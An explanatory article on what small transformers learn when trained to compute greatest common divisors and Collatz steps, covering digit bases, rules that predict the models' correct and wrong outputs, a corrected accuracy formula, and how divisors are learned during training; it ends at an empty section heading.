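# Explaining what transformers predict when trained on greatest common divisors and Collatz sequences

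## The two tasks, the models and the idea of a behavioural explanation

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two positive integers is the largest integer that divides both; for 8 and 12 it is 4. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, can partly learn to compute GCDs from examples alone. Charton (2024), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained transformers on pairs of integers up to a million, written in decimal. The best of six models gave the right GCD for 84.7% of random pairs. But it got only 13 of the GCD values from 1 to 100 right, and when the true GCD was 15, it almost always output 5.

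The mistake is regular. A base-10 model also outputs 5 for pairs with GCD 35, 45 or 55, and 10 for pairs with GCD 30. Three short rules cover both these outputs and the correct ones (the model outputs the largest number on a learned list that divides both inputs). Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, later found comparable rules for a harder function, taken from the Collatz sequence. Both sets of rules come from comparing inputs with outputs, without examining the networks' internals. Anyone with a copy of the model can check such a rule, but it is harder to establish whether the rule also describes the network's calculation, because two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways.

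François Charton, then at Meta AI, posted the GCD study, *Can transformers learn the greatest common divisor?* (2023), in August 2023 and published the final version at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. The Collatz study, which he wrote with Ashvni Narayanan of the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute, followed in November 2025. By then Charton had moved to the company Axiom Math.

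The GCD matters in practice because it is used to reduce fractions to lowest terms. For example, dividing the top and bottom of 160/120 by their GCD, 40, gives 4/3. When Charton trained transformers on fractions, they learned to identify the larger of two fractions almost perfectly, but their accuracy at reducing a fraction to lowest terms never passed 0.21% in any of the four bases tried.

### Numbers as strings of digits

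A transformer does not take in a number as a quantity. It processes a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary, so the experimenter has to choose how an integer becomes a sequence. Both studies use digits in a base B. In base B the string $d_m \ldots d_1 d_0$ stands for

$$d_m B^m + \ldots + d_1 B + d_0,$$

with every digit between 0 and B − 1. Each digit is one token, even when people would need two characters to write it: in base 30, "10" is a single symbol. In the GCD study a plus sign precedes each integer and shows where it begins. The pair (8, 12) in base 10 is then the five-token sequence + 8 + 1 2, and the correct output is + 4.

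Here is the fact that the GCD of 160 and 120 is 40, in four bases (a space separates the digits in base 30, where one digit can need two characters):

| Base | 160 | 120 | GCD (40) | Input tokens, with signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10100000 | 1111000 | 101000 | 17 |
| 6 | 424 | 320 | 104 | 8 |
| 10 | 160 | 120 | 40 | 8 |
| 30 | 5 10 | 4 0 | 1 10 | 6 |

The arithmetic is the same in every row, but the base changes the learning problem, because a larger base gives shorter strings over a larger vocabulary.

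The base also determines which divisibility tests need only the last digit. In base 10, the last digit is enough to test divisibility by 2, 5 and 10, but testing divisibility by 3 requires every digit. In base 30, the last digit is enough for 3 as well. For example, the last digit of 160 in base 30 is 10, which is not a multiple of 3, so 160 is not one either. Because 31 is prime, the last digit in base 31 is enough to test divisibility only by 31.

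All integers that leave the same remainder, or residue, when divided by m form a residue class modulo m. For example, 5, 13 and 21 belong to the same class modulo 8 because each leaves remainder 5. When m is a power of two, $2^p$, the members of a class share their last p binary digits. In binary, 5, 13 and 21 are 101, 1101 and 10101, which all end in 101. The Collatz results are easiest to state in terms of these classes.

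### How the models learn

Training repeats one short cycle many times. For the GCD task, a program draws two integers (the operands) uniformly at random between 1 and $10^6$, computes their GCD (the outcome), and turns all three numbers into digit tokens. The encoder, the first half of the transformer, converts each input token into a vector of 512 numbers and passes the vectors through layers in which every position can use information from every other. The decoder, the second half, then produces the answer one token at a time. At each position, it uses the encoder's vectors and the preceding answer tokens to assign a probability to every symbol in the vocabulary.

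The cross-entropy loss measures how far these probabilities are from the truth. For an input x with correct answer tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ it is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

The loss is zero only when the model gives probability 1 to each correct token. It does not depend on mathematical closeness, so if the true GCD is 15, an output of 5 gains nothing from being a divisor of 15. An optimiser (Adam, in both studies) adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss, and this repeats with new pairs. In the GCD study, the loss is averaged over a batch of 256 pairs. The procedure supplies neither the concept of division nor Euclid's algorithm, the textbook method of finding a GCD by repeated division with remainder.

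Charton's standard GCD model has four layers, 512 dimensions and 8 attention heads, which gives it 33.7 million adjustable parameters in base 10. Size has little effect on accuracy, since Charton's base-10 models ranged from 0.3 million to 714 million parameters and all ended between 83.3% and 84.7%. A shortage of parameters therefore does not explain why the model gives the wrong answer for a GCD of 15.

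Both studies measure training time in epochs of 300,000 freshly generated examples. After each epoch, the experimenters test the model on 100,000 random inputs. Accuracy is the share of uniformly drawn test inputs for which the model's entire output is correct.

The fresh data are what rule out memorising. There are $10^{12}$ possible pairs of operands, and a run of 1,000 epochs uses 300 million of them, or 0.03%. Of 100,000 test pairs, then, only about 30 will have turned up in training, far too few to account for an accuracy of 84.7%. (This reasoning holds for operands drawn uniformly. If a training set favours small numbers, the same small pairs come up again and again, and a model can learn some of them by heart.)

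When the training set is fixed, a model can fit it long before it does well on new examples. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers on a single step of the Collatz sequence, reusing one limited set of integers throughout each run. In bases 6 and 8, every model fitted its training set within 1,500 optimisation steps. But in base 8, models trained on about four thousand integers or fewer needed tens of thousands more steps to do well on new integers, or never did. Charton's models see new examples throughout training, so this gap between training and test accuracy cannot arise.

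### Two scores for a GCD model

Charton tests every GCD model on two sets of 100,000 pairs, and the two can give very different impressions of the same model.

The natural test set consists of uniformly drawn pairs. Small GCDs dominate it, because the probability that two random integers have GCD k is

$$P(\gcd(a,b)=k) = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2},$$

a result that Charton credits to Ernesto Cesàro (1883). About 61% of random pairs have GCD 1 and 15% have GCD 2. Only about one pair in 370 has GCD 15. Accuracy is the score on this set.

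To build the stratified test set, a program picks k uniformly between 1 and 100, draws two integers up to $10^6/k$ with no common divisor above 1, and multiplies both by k. Each GCD value from 1 to 100 therefore gets about 1,000 examples. A model's count of correct GCDs is the number of these values it predicts correctly on this set.

The formula for the natural set explains how the base-10 model can reach 84.7% accuracy while getting only 13 of the 100 GCD values right. The GCD is 1, 2, 4 or 5 for 82% of random pairs, and the model gets all four values right. Its other nine correct values add roughly two percentage points. The 87 values it gets wrong are rare enough that together they lower its accuracy by only about 15 points. In base 997, the model got only the value 1 right and still reached 61.3% accuracy. The best model in this first group of experiments, in base 420, scored 96.8% while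 getting 62 of the 100 values wrong.

Both scores are valid. Accuracy is the right measure for someone who wants the GCD of two random numbers and can tolerate an occasional error. But it is weak evidence that a network has learned the function, and Charton draws the same lesson about judging arithmetic models by benchmark results.

### The Collatz task

A Collatz sequence starts from any positive integer and repeatedly applies one rule, which halves n if it is even and replaces it with (3n + 1)/2 if it is odd. Charton and Narayanan trained models to predict what they call the long Collatz step, κ(n), which maps an odd integer n to the odd integer reached after one run of tripling steps and one run of halvings. For example, κ(7) = 13, because the sequence runs 7, 11, 17, 26, 13.

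The Collatz models resemble the GCD models, with four encoder layers, a single decoder layer, 512 dimensions and 8 heads. Inputs are odd integers drawn uniformly up to $10^{12}$. Charton and Narayanan trained 56 models, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples each. This is 0.06% of the $5 \cdot 10^{11}$ possible inputs, so memorising helps no more than it does in the GCD task. Final accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32.

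A GCD model mostly has to choose among a few common answers, so an experimenter can go through them one by one. This is impractical for the long Collatz step, which takes 23.5 million different values on the first 50 million odd integers. Charton and Narayanan instead group test integers by residue class modulo a power of two and measure accuracy within each class.

### Explaining a model from the outside

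A behavioural explanation here means a rule, found from inputs and outputs alone, that predicts both a model's correct outputs and its mistakes. The mistakes are harder to predict. Knowing that the base-10 model fails on GCD 15, for example, isn't enough to predict what it will output for GCD 35 or GCD 21. A rule must predict those outputs in advance (5 for GCD 35 and 1 for GCD 21, which match the model's outputs), so that tests on new pairs can show if the rule is wrong.

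Charton and Narayanan treat models as "deterministic black boxes". They look for a pattern in the outputs, use known mathematics to guess at a reason for it, and test the guess on chosen inputs. The approach suits arithmetic, where the correct answer is never in dispute, examples are easy to generate, and number theory is a source of candidate patterns. It would be much harder to apply to tasks such as summarising a news article, because nobody has a theory of what the right answer is or what errors to expect.

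Internal inspection is the study of a model's weights and of the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output, called activations. It includes interventions, in which a researcher changes some of those numbers and observes what happens to the output. Behavioural work ranges from grammar tests for early language models to error analyses such as *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), which sorts the addition mistakes of commercial language models into types. Internal inspection goes back to studies of hidden units in the 1980s and is now mostly called mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys its history and methods.

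Behavioural and mechanistic explanations overlap in practice. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) set out to study the internals of transformers that extract a chosen digit of a number in a chosen base, but they first established from outputs alone that the models were right on 99.83% of held-out cases. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls a strict dichotomy between the two approaches misleading, partly because researchers who intervene on a component rely on behaviour to infer what it does. The GCD and Collatz studies are still clearly behavioural, because their rules rest on outputs and number theory, not on measurements of the models' internals.

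### Small networks and frontier systems

The networks in both studies start from random weights and train only on a single function. They have no tools and must give the answer without intermediate working. Their failures do not measure what frontier systems of 2026 can do.

Large language models also make arithmetic errors, but the known ones look different. Bie and colleagues asked models released up to 2025 for only the sum of two numbers of up to 100 digits. Two kinds of error, misaligning the two numbers and mishandling a borderline carry, accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, probably because its tokeniser groups digits in threes. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, most of its errors disappeared because it usually computed the sum with a short Python script.

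## Three rules that predict a GCD model's answers

A GCD model's answer depends almost entirely on the true GCD k, whichever two integers the model receives, so one can treat the answer as a function f(k). Charton describes this function with three rules:

- R1: for almost all pairs (99.9%) with GCD k, the model outputs the same number, f(k). The answer is correct when f(k) = k.
- R2: the correct answers are products of primes that divide the base B.
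- R3: f(k) is the largest correct answer that divides k.

If D stands for the set of correct answers, R3 becomes

$$f(k) = \max\{d \in D : d \text{ divides } k\}.$$

The divisors of 15 are 1, 3, 5 and 15. In base 10 only 1 and 5 belong to D, and the model outputs 5.

R2 limits what D can contain but does not fully determine it. In base 10, R2 allows 32 and 64, but the model gets neither right. The highest power of each prime in D has to be found by experiment. In base 10 these powers are 16 and 25, so D contains the products of {1, 2, 4, 8, 16} with {1, 5, 25}. Thirteen of those products are at most 100, which matches the number of correct GCDs Charton reports.

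There is an equivalent formula that makes the rules easier to apply. Write $v_p(k)$ for the number of times the prime p divides k, and $e_p$ for the exponent of the highest power of p that the model has learned. Then

$$f(k) = \prod_{p \mid B} p^{\min(v_p(k),\, e_p)}.$$

In base 10, $e_2 = 4$ and $e_5 = 2$. The 13 correct answers are enough to determine both exponents. The rules then predict the outputs for the other 87 GCD values without further fitting, so most of the evidence for the rules comes from the wrong answers.

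### Checking the rules against the published predictions

Charton published the most common output, and how often it occurred, for every GCD from 1 to 100 in six bases. Four GCD values show how the rules work in three of them:

| True GCD | Output in base 2 | Output in base 10 | Output in base 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) |
| 15 | 1 (100%) | 5 (100%) | 15 (100%) |
| 32 | 32 (99.9%) | 16 (99.9%) | 8 (100%) |
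| 36 | 4 (100%) | 4 (100%) | 36 (100%) |

If the GCD is 7, the model predicts 1 in bases 2, 10 and 30, because 7 doesn't divide any of them. If the GCD is 15, it predicts 1 in base 2, 5 in base 10 and 15 in base 30, because 10 is divisible by 5 but not 3, and only 30 is divisible by both. If the GCD is 36, which is 4 × 9, it predicts 4 in bases 2 and 10, which aren't divisible by 3, and correctly predicts 36 in base 30.

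The row for 32 shows why R3 refers to the largest correct answer and not to the largest product of the base's primes. Charton used the simpler wording in the introduction to the first version of the study. Under that wording, the predicted answer would be 32 in all three bases, since 32 is a power of 2 and 2 divides each base. But the base-10 model had learned powers of 2 only up to 16, and the base-30 model only up to 8.

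R3 reproduces all 600 published outputs (100 GCD values in each of bases 2, 4, 10, 30, 31 and 420). The frequencies support R1 almost as well. Most are 100%, and the lowest is 98.7%, for GCD 32 in base 4, where about 13 of the roughly 1,000 test pairs got some other answer.

Charton's statement of R2 includes 27 among the correct answers for base 30, but in the detailed predictions the base-30 model answers 9 for GCD 27 and 18 for GCD 54. The best base-30 model learned 27 only at epoch 660, so the detailed predictions probably come from an earlier point in training or from another run. They fit R3 if 27 is removed from the list of correct answers.

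R1 also concerns how the model combines the two operands. Suppose one operand is divisible by 8 and the other is divisible by 4 but not by 8. A model that used only one operand would sometimes answer 8. The base-10 model almost always answers 4, which is correct.

### Why the base matters

The last-digit tests described earlier are a special case of a more general rule, which suggests a reason for R2. Take an integer a in base B and split off its last n digits:

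$$a = qB^n + r,$$

where r is the number formed by those digits. If d divides $B^n$, then d divides a exactly when it divides r. The last n digits settle the question, and the others are irrelevant. If d has a prime factor that does not divide B, no number of final digits is enough.

In a prime base, this test amounts to counting zeros. An integer is divisible by $B^n$ when its last n digits are 0. Charton suggests that a model in a prime base counts the zeros at the end of each operand, takes the smaller count z, and outputs $B^z$. In base 2, 8 is 1000 and 12 is 1100. The smaller count is two, so the output is $2^2 = 4$, which is correct. The integers 7 and 14 are 111 and 1110 in base 2. The smaller count is zero, so the output is 1, but the true GCD is 7.

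In a composite base, a divisor corresponds to a list of possible endings for its multiples. An integer in base 10 is divisible by 25 if it ends in 00, 25, 50 or 75. The list for 4 has 25 two-digit endings, and the list for 8 has 125 three-digit endings. According to Charton, the model learns to compare the endings of both operands with these lists and outputs the largest divisor whose list contains both endings.

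If this is roughly right, bases with the same prime factors should lead to similar models, and they do. Charton's models in bases 2, 4 and 1024 all get seven GCDs right, with accuracies from 81.4% to 81.6%. The strings they process are very different: an integer just below a million has 20 digits in base 2 and two in base 1024. Bases 10, 100 and 1000 all reach 84.7%. (The Collatz models behave differently here. As Charton and Narayanan point out, their learning pattern is the same in every base.)

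The pattern appears very early in training. *Int2Int* (Charton, 2025), the manual for a software package that runs such experiments, includes the log of a base-1000 GCD model after one epoch. The model got 8,323 of 10,000 test pairs right, including 5,948 of 5,949 pairs with GCD 1, 1,591 of 1,593 with GCD 2 and all 244 with GCD 5. The other correct answers were all for pairs with GCD 4, 8, 10, 20 or 40. All eight of these values have no prime factors other than 2 and 5. The model got all three pairs with GCD 40 right. It had presumably seen few such pairs in training too, but it could already handle 8 and 5. It got no pair with GCD 25 right, although the last base-1000 digit is enough to test whether a number is divisible by 25.

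Evidence from a different task also supports this. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained networks to add numbers of up to six digits in bases 10, 15 and 16, then used probes, simple classifiers that try to recover a property from a network's activations. The probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 perfectly from the base-10 network and remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 from the base-15 network, but did no better than guessing in base 16. The paper says this is because 10 and 15 split into two smaller factors with no common divisor above 1, while 16 does not. The last digit shows whether a number is even in base 16, as it does in base 10, so a network won't necessarily learn a test just because it is easy. The task also matters. GCD models in bases 2, 4 and 1024 have no such difficulty with powers of 2, and a GCD model cannot lower its loss very far without testing divisibility.

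### Are the last two digits the limit?

Charton also claims that in practice the models learn only divisors that can be tested from the last two digits. Charton's examples are bases 210 and 420. Since $210^2$ is divisible by 4 but not by 8, two digits are enough to test divisibility by 4 in base 210, but three are needed for 8. The base-210 model learns 4 but not 8. In base 420, two digits are enough for 16 but not for 32, and the model learns 16 but not 32.

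The same check on other bases gives a less tidy picture:

| Base | Divisor | Final digits needed | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 4, 9, 25, 49 | 2 | yes |
| 210 | 8 | 3 | no |
| 420 | 9, 16, 25 | 2 | yes |
| 420 | 49 | 2 | no |
| 420 | 32 | 3 | no |
| 30 | 8 | 3 | yes, around epoch 220 |
| 30 | 27 | 3 | yes, at epoch 660 |
| 10 | 8 | 3 | yes |
| 10 | 16 | 4 | yes |
| 10 | 32 | 5 | no |
| 2 | 32 | 5 | yes |
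| 2 | 64 | 6 | yes |

The base-10 model rules out a general two-digit limit, because it predicts GCDs of 8 and 16 almost perfectly, and divisibility by these numbers depends on the last three and four digits. The base-2 model correctly predicts a GCD of 64 in 98.9% of cases, and divisibility by 64 depends on the last six binary digits.

Charton's discussion section gives another version of the claim, that the models learn products of divisors of $B^2$. If this means the divisors of $B^2$ themselves, it excludes 32 in base 2, which the same paragraph lists as learned. If it means any product of those divisors, it includes 8 in base 210 (as 2 × 4), which the model does not learn.

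The number of possible endings may matter more than the number of digits. The models learned 16 in base 10, which involves 10,000 possible endings, and 27 in base 30, which involves 27,000. They did not learn 32 in base 10, which involves 100,000, or 16 in base 30, which involves 810,000. But this doesn't hold everywhere either, since a base-1000 model learns 16, which involves a million possible two-digit endings.

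Rarity complicates any such comparison. Divisors that need more digits are usually larger, so they divide both numbers in fewer training pairs. For example, 49 divides both in about one pair in 2,400. That may be why the base-420 model did not learn 49, although it learned 9 and 25, which also need two digits.

R1 and R3 do not depend on any of this. They relate the true GCD to the output, and they hold in both base 10 and base 210. The evidence for them is much better than for any particular account of how a network uses the digits.

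### Deriving accuracy from the rules

The rules also predict a model's accuracy on random pairs, even though accuracy played no part in finding them. A model that follows the rules is right exactly when the true GCD belongs to D, so its accuracy is the total probability of the values in D.

That probability comes from the formula introduced earlier, $P(\gcd = k) = 6/(\pi^2 k^2)$. *Limit Theorems for Empirical Density of Greatest Common Divisors* (Mehrdad and Zhu, 2013) gives a short argument for it. Two random integers have GCD k when both are multiples of k, which happens with probability $1/k^2$, and the numbers left after dividing by k have no common factor greater than 1. The second condition has the same probability c for every k, so $P(\gcd = k) = c/k^2$. These probabilities must add up to 1, and the sum of $1/k^2$ over all positive integers is $\pi^2/6$, so c must be $6/\pi^2$, or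 about 0.608.

Sources differ on who proved this first. Mehrdad and Zhu credit Cesàro with the case k = 1, while *On the least common multiple of several random integers* (2019) credits Dirichlet. The formula is exact only in the limit of ever larger integers, but the error is negligible for the operands here, which stop at a million. According to *The probability that two random integers are coprime* (2016), Mertens and later Walfisz bounded the error for integers up to n, and their bounds shrink only slightly more slowly than 1/n. At n = 1,000,000, that is on the order of a thousandth of a percentage point.

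Now suppose that a model has learned every product of the primes dividing B. In base 10 these are the numbers $2^i 5^j$, and the sum of $1/k^2$ over all of them splits into two factors:

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{16} + \ldots\right)\left(1 + \frac{1}{25} + \frac{1}{625} + \ldots\right) = \frac{4}{3} \cdot \frac{25}{24}.$$

Multiplying out the brackets produces each number $1/(2^i 5^j)^2$ exactly once. The same works for any base, which gives

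$$A(B) = \frac{6}{\pi^2} \prod_{p \mid B} \frac{p^2}{p^2 - 1}.$$

For base 10 the result is 84.4%, and Charton measured 84.7%.

The same formula follows from considering when the model fails. It fails when some prime that does not divide the base B divides both operands. A given prime r divides both with probability $1/r^2$, and for large integers these events are independent for different primes, so the model succeeds with probability equal to the product of $1 - 1/r^2$ over all primes r that do not divide B. Over all primes, the product is $6/\pi^2$. Dividing out the factors for primes that divide B gives the formula above.

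### A correction to the published theory

Charton's appendix also derives accuracies from the rules, but it combines the primes differently. For a single prime it has the same formula as above. For a base with two primes p and q, it uses

$$A(B) = 1 - \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,(1 - A(p))(1 - A(q)).$$

In the same notation, the correct relation is

$$A(B) = \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,A(p)\,A(q).$$

The published version has the right factor but applies it to the failure rates instead of the accuracies. Multiplying failure rates cannot work because base-2 and base-5 models both fail on a GCD of 10, yet a base-10 model gets it right.

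The error in the published formula is easy to see in an extreme case such as base 1994, which is 2 × 997. The prime 997 divides both operands in about one pair in a million, so adding it to base 2 should leave the theoretical accuracy at 81.1%, but the formula gives 87.8%.

The table below compares both formulas with Charton's measurements, which come from the best of six models for each base. The recalculated column uses the product formula and does not appear in Charton's paper.

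| Primes dividing the base | Bases | Correct GCDs | Measured accuracy (%) | Published theory (%) | Recalculated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 4, 1024 | 7, 7, 7 | 81.6, 81.4, 81.5 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 68.9 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 64.0 | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| 11 | 11 | 2 | 61.8 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| 31 | 31 | 2 | 61.3 | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| 211 | 211 | 1 | 61.3 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
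| 997 | 997 | 1 | 61.3 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| 2, 3 | 6, 12 | 19, 19 | 91.5, 91.5 | 90.2 | 91.2 |
| 2, 5 | 10, 100, 1000 | 13, 13, 14 | 84.7, 84.7, 84.7 | 88.6 | 84.4 |
| 3, 5 | 15 | 9 | 71.7 | 80.3 | 71.2 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 30, 60 | 27, 28 | 94.7, 95.0 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 210, 420 | 32, 38 | 95.5, 96.8 | 96.3 | 97.0 |

(The published figure for base 15 seems to contain a second slip, since Charton's own formula gives 80.9%.)

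Under the published theory, the base-10 model scores 3.9 points below the highest accuracy that a model following the rules could reach, and the base-15 model scores 8.6 points below it, while the base-6 and base-12 models score 1.3 points above it. Charton attributes the shortfalls to powers that the models had not learned and the surpluses to sampling error in the test set, but neither effect is large enough. The powers missing in base 10 (32, 64, 125 and so on, with their products) have a combined probability of about 0.1%. On a test of 100,000 pairs, the standard error at 91% accuracy is only about 0.09 points, so a 1.3-point surplus is far too large to be chance.

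The product formula removes both problems. Most of the measured values are now 0.3 to 0.7 points above the prediction, and bases 211 and 997 show how much of this gap is noise. Their models get only the value 1 right, so by R3 they answer 1 to practically everything, and their true accuracy must be 60.8%. Charton measured 61.3% for both. Each epoch uses a new test set, and the published figure is probably the best result over many epochs and six models, which would bias it upward. The excess of 0.5 points is a little over three standard errors, about what one would expect from the best of a thousand tests.

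Base 210 still stands out, at 1.5 points below the recalculated value, but here Charton's explanation does work. The model had not learned 8, which divides both operands in one pair out of 64. Adding up the probabilities of only the products it had learned gives 95.3%, against a measured 95.5%. The same calculation gives 94.6% for base 30 (measured 94.7%) and 96.7% for base 420 (measured 96.8%).

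So the published theory made the rules look less accurate than they are. Taken at face value, the 8.6-point gap in base 15 would mean that the model broke the rules on a large share of pairs. Once the corrected calculation accounts for powers the model hasn't learned, it matches the measurements to within a few tenths of a point.

### Model size and other networks

The number of correct GCDs varies from 1 in bases 211 and 997 to 38 in base 420. This variation depends almost entirely on the base and very little on the size of the network. For 12 bases, Charton compared the standard model with one-layer networks of 32 to 512 dimensions and with networks of up to 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. All 18 sizes scored between 61.1% and 61.4% in base 31. In base 30, the smallest network scored 93.3% and the largest 93.4%.

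The small differences that remain seem to reflect what each network had learned. In base 30, five of the 18 networks scored 94.6% or 94.7%, and the other 13 scored between 93.3% and 93.8%. The rules give 93.4% for a model that has learned 4, 9 and 25 but not 8 or 27, and 94.5% for one that has also learned 8. Base 10 shows a similar split. Fifteen networks scored at least 84.2%, and three scored 83.3% or 83.4%, close to the 83.1% that the rules give for a model that hasn't learned 8. Those three were among the four largest. Charton did not publish these networks' individual predictions, so the link to 8 is an inference from their accuracies.

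A base-12 network with 117 million parameters has a published accuracy of 81.4%, while all the others in that base scored at least 91.0%. The figure may be a misprint for 91.4%, but it is also close to what a model would score if it had learned the powers of 2 and never learned 3.

The results are not specific to transformers. Charton also trained LSTMs and GRUs, two older kinds of network that process a sequence one token at a time. After 500 epochs, they got 15 GCDs right in base 10, two in base 31 and between 34 and 38 in base 420. R2 allows at most 15 in base 10, because only 15 numbers up to 100 are products of powers of 2 and 5. Charton did not publish these networks' wrong answers, which are needed to test R3.

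Changing the training data can improve a model's results where enlarging the network does not. In *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained base-1000 models on about a billion examples each. When nearly every example was new, the models got 27 GCDs right on average. When the training set consisted of 25 million examples, each repeated about 42 times, the average rose to 62. Both averages are well above 15, so these models must have learned divisors with prime factors other than 2 and 5. R2 does not allow such divisors, and models in large bases learn them only late in training.

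## How GCD models add new divisors during training

The list of correct answers, D, grows in jumps. Charton's base-30 model starts with the products of {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 9} and {1, 5}, which give 17 correct GCDs up to 100. It then adds one prime power at a time:

| Epoch (approximate) | New prime power | Products that become correct with it | Correct GCDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 50, 75, 100 | 21 |
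| 220 | 8 | 24, 40, 72 | 25 |
| 660 | 27 | 54 | 27 |

R1 to R3 hold throughout, according to Charton, so the rules stay the same and only D changes.

The batches follow from the formula for f(k). When the model learns 8, the exponent $e_2$ rises from 2 to 3, which changes the output for all 12 multiples of 8 up to 100. Four of them become correct because the model already handles their other factors. Under the rules, the other eight change from one wrong answer to another. For example, the output for GCD 56 goes from 4 to 8, and the output for GCD 80 goes from 20 to 40. The detailed model predictions that Charton reports for base 30, taken after this step, show 8 and 40. So the model seems to have learned one new test that applies to every pair, rather than four separate answers.

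Models do not always learn the more common divisor first. In base 30, the model learned 25 before 8, although 25 divides both operands in only one pair out of 625 and 8 does so in one out of 64. The likely reason is that testing for 25 in base 30 requires only the last two digits, while testing for 8 requires three. In base 210, where 9, 25 and 49 all require two digits, the model learned the more common divisors first. Charton reports in *Learning the greatest common divisor: Explainable predictions in transformers*, a 2023 workshop version of the study, that it learned 9 at epoch 30, 25 at epoch 400 and 49 at epoch 500.

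Adding rare GCDs to the training data speeds up the steps. When Charton drew 5% of the training pairs so that all GCDs from 1 to 100 were equally common, the base-30 model reached 25 correct GCDs in 30 epochs instead of 250, and 27 correct GCDs in 175 epochs instead of 660. This changed the data only modestly, raising the share of pairs in which 8 divides both operands from 1.6% to 2.1%, and the share in which 27 does from 0.14% to 0.28%. The same method failed in large bases. Of 17 bases from 625 to 10,000, six ended with the same number of correct GCDs as before and 11 with fewer.

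### Small primes in large bases

In base 1000, Charton's model correctly predicted 13 GCDs after 84 epochs, all products of 2s and 5s. The training loss then stayed flat for about 100 epochs. At epoch 188 the model got 0.2% of pairs with GCD 3 right, and at epoch 193 it got 93% right, after training on only about 100,000 such pairs in those five epochs. By epoch 220 it correctly predicted 22 GCDs, because learning 3 also allowed it to predict eight multiples of 3 (6, 12, 15, 24, 30, 48, 60 and 75).

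Since 3 does not divide 1000, this breaks R2. Charton calls the revised rules G1 to G3. G1 and G3 are essentially R1 and R3. Under G2, which replaces R2, the correct answers are products of primes that divide the base and of small primes. G2 is weaker than R2 because it does not specify which small primes a model will have learned at a given time.

The wrong predictions still follow G3. At epoch 220, the base-1000 model predicted 3 for GCD 9, 6 for GCD 18 and 15 for GCD 45, as expected if it had learned 3 but not 9. Its predictions for GCD 32 were split between 16 and 32, a brief exception to G1 while it was learning 32.

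Charton trained models in 16 large bases for up to 1,300 epochs. The table shows some of them, with the epoch at which the model first reached 90% accuracy on each new divisor:

| Base | Learned powers of the base's primes | Other divisors (epoch) | Correct GCDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 625 = 5⁴ | 5, 25 | 2 (634) | 6 |
| 2017 (prime) | none | 2 (142), 3 (392) | 4 |
| 2023 = 7 × 17² | 7, 17 | 3 (101), 2 (205), 4 (599) | 16 |
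| 2209 = 47² | 47 | 2 (111), 3 (260), 9 (937) | 8 |
| 2401 = 7⁴, one run | 7, 49 | 2 (39), 3 (346) | 10 |
| 2401 = 7⁴, another run | 7, 49 | 3 (117), 2 (399), 4 (642) | 14 |
| 2744 = 2³ × 7³ | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 7, 49 | 3 (543), 5 (1315) | 30 |
| 4913 = 17³ | 17 | 2 (54), 3 (138), 4 (648), 5 (873) | 17 |

Multiplying out the learned factors reproduces the number of correct GCDs in every row except base 2744, where it gives 31 instead of 30.

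Models usually learn new divisors in increasing order, but not always. The base-2023 model learned 3 before 2, and the base-2209 model learned 9 without ever learning 4. The two base-2401 runs differ, so the order depends partly on the random starting weights, and G1 to G3 don't predict it.

Learning small primes greatly increases accuracy on random pairs. In base 2023, accuracy rose from 63% to 91%. The method of the previous section gives 62.3% for a model that has learned only 7 and 17, and 90.8% once it has also learned 2, 3 and 4.

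A similar pattern occurs in modular exponentiation. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained models to compute the remainder when $a^b$ is divided by c, for c up to 100. Accuracy for c = 23, 46, 69 and 92, the multiples of 23 in that range, rose from about 20% to 100% between epochs 1725 and 1750.

### Whether this is grokking

Alethea Power and colleagues first described grokking in 2022, in networks that fitted a small training set perfectly and only much later did well on new examples. Charton quotes their definition, "generalization far after overfitting", and acknowledges that the GCD results do not meet it, since a model that keeps receiving new pairs cannot overfit. The GCD models resemble those networks in that their accuracy rises suddenly after a long stretch of flat loss, but explanations of grokking that depend on memorising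 a training set may not apply to them.

Other explanations of such plateaus do not involve memorisation. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied a toy network that receives T random vectors of dimension d and must output a fixed linear function of the last one. It has to learn both the function and which vector to attend to. Attention starts evenly spread over all T vectors, so the relevant one contributes little and the weights that compute the function improve slowly. Attention cannot improve until these weights are partly right. After that, progress on each speeds up the other, and the loss falls sharply. The plateau's length grows roughly in proportion to $T\sqrt{d}$.

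A test for divisibility by 3 might produce a similar plateau, since knowing the remainders of single digits helps little until the network also combines them correctly. But Zucchet and colleagues did not study GCDs, and attention can't be essential to learning small primes, because Charton's LSTMs and GRUs, which are not built around attention, learned them too. In base 2023, three of the four recurrent configurations reached 11 correct GCDs, which is the number of products up to 100 that use each of 2, 3, 7 and 17 at most once.

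### Training on smaller numbers

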